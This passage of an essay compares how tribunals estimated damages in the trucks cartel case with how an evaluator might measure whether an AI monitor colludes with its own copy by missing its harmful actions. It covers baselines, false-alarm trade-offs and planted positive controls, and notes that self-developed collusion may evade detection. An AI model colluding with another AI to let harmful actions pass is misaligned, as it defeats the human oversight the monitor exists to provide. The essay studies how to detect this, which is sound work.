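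Sometimes both sides agree on the test that would settle a dispute but can't run it. The experts in the trucks case agreed that DAF earned higher margins each time it introduced trucks that met a new emissions standard. The buyers' expert attributed this to the cartel, and DAF's expert attributed it to other improvements that arrived at the same time. Both accepted that the obvious test was whether margins also rose with standards introduced before or after the cartel. But the records from before the cartel didn't identify individual types of truck, and the manufacturers had already discussed the next standard before the cartel ended. The tribunal attributed the extra margin to the cartel, partly because the manufacturers had tried to coordinate these price increases. Evaluators of AI systems can usually run the kind of comparison that was missing here.

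### Whose loss counts?

The monitor looks strict against the equilibrium baseline of 65 because that baseline accepts some missed harm in exchange for fewer false alarms. Someone who thinks only of the people harmed will reject that exchange and count all 30 misses. We can't settle by measurement whose losses ought to matter, but facts about the trade-off between false alarms and missed harm can still narrow the disagreement.

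Suppose the monitor also reviews 1,000 harmless actions and wrongly flags 20. If it still flags only 20 after the evaluator removes the clues, it has caught 8 more harmful actions without raising more false alarms, so concern about false alarms is no reason to excuse the shortfall. If false alarms rise to 90 instead, the monitor is flagging both harmful and harmless actions more often, with about nine extra false alarms for each additional catch.

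Those false alarms may matter even to someone who cares only about preventing harm. If reviewers have to check 168 alerts instead of 90, they may overlook real problems. The evaluator could measure how many harmful actions reviewers stop with each list. If they stop 65 with the shorter list and 60 with the longer one, the monitor that produced the shorter list protects people better, even though it flags fewer harmful actions.

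Counting actions also hides how serious they are. Suppose 5 of the 100 harmful actions could destroy a company's data, and the monitor misses 4 of those when it can identify its copy but only 1 when it can't. Those 3 extra misses would matter more to the company than the other 5 in the 8-point shortfall. Nakamura and colleagues use a definition that lets an evaluator replace the team's objective with another measure, so the same runs can provide separate results for users, reviewers and outsiders.

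Courts consider only the losses of the people who brought the claim. The truck manufacturers had also agreed when to introduce cleaner engines. The Competition Appeal Tribunal noted that a delay might have harmed the environment but saw no obvious reason why it would have cost Royal Mail and BT money. The 5 percent award therefore does not measure the cartel's total harm, just as a monitor's catch rate does not reflect losses the evaluator left out.

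### What an evaluator should report

The evaluator should state the question before choosing a baseline, because this narrows the range of estimates more than any statistical refinement. A buyer deciding whether to replace the monitor needs the comparison with another model. Someone investigating favouritism towards a copy needs the test that hides authorship. That test narrows the range from between −5 and 30 points to between 5 and 8, before sampling error.

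The evaluator should also fix the baseline, the corrections and the number of actions before seeing the results. In the trucks case, the buyers' expert changed how he handled the financial crisis only after the standard approach had given results unhelpful to his client. The Competition Appeal Tribunal criticized both the change and his lack of openness about it, although it thought the new approach had some merit. Deciding early is not enough, however. The tribunal also suspected that DAF's expert had formed his theory of why the cartel was harmless years before he saw detailed data, and that this had shaped his later work. An evaluator who commits to one baseline in advance can still pick the one that suits them, so committing to several is safer.

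The CNMC advises experts to explain why they rejected other baselines, test how much the answer depends on their most disputed assumptions, and say whether the estimate is a minimum or a maximum. If different methods give very different answers, experts can choose the best-supported one or combine those without serious weaknesses, but they shouldn't average them automatically. They should also share their data and code where confidentiality allows. For the invented monitor, this would mean reporting both the 8-point estimate and the corrected 5-point one, and noting that only the first excludes zero.

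The evaluator should match skill and difficulty using cases outside the main test. When neither the monitor nor the comparison model has any connection to the author of the harmful actions, both should catch about as many of them. A general coding test was not enough to ensure this for the invented monitor. The two sets of actions should also be about equally hard for several unrelated models to catch. Exact matches are unlikely, so the evaluator should report the remaining differences and how correcting for them changes the result.

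Finally, the evaluator needs to know whether the whole procedure can detect collusion. Positive controls are runs in which the evaluator plants collusion, for example by instructing the monitor to pass some of its copy's harmful actions. Negative controls are runs in which collusion can't occur, such as when the monitor reviews an unrelated model it has never encountered. They should include cases that look like collusion but aren't, such as two models that share a blind spot because they learned from the same faulty examples.

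Suppose the procedure finds a shortfall of at least 8 points in 9 of 20 positive controls and 1 of 20 negative controls. Such a shortfall is then about nine times as common with planted collusion as without it, although 20 runs of each kind give only a rough estimate. The procedure also misses more than half of the planted cases, so a result below 8 points would be weak evidence that the monitor is honest. Collusion that a model developed on its own might be even harder to detect, because the evaluator wouldn't know which actions the monitor had chosen to let through.
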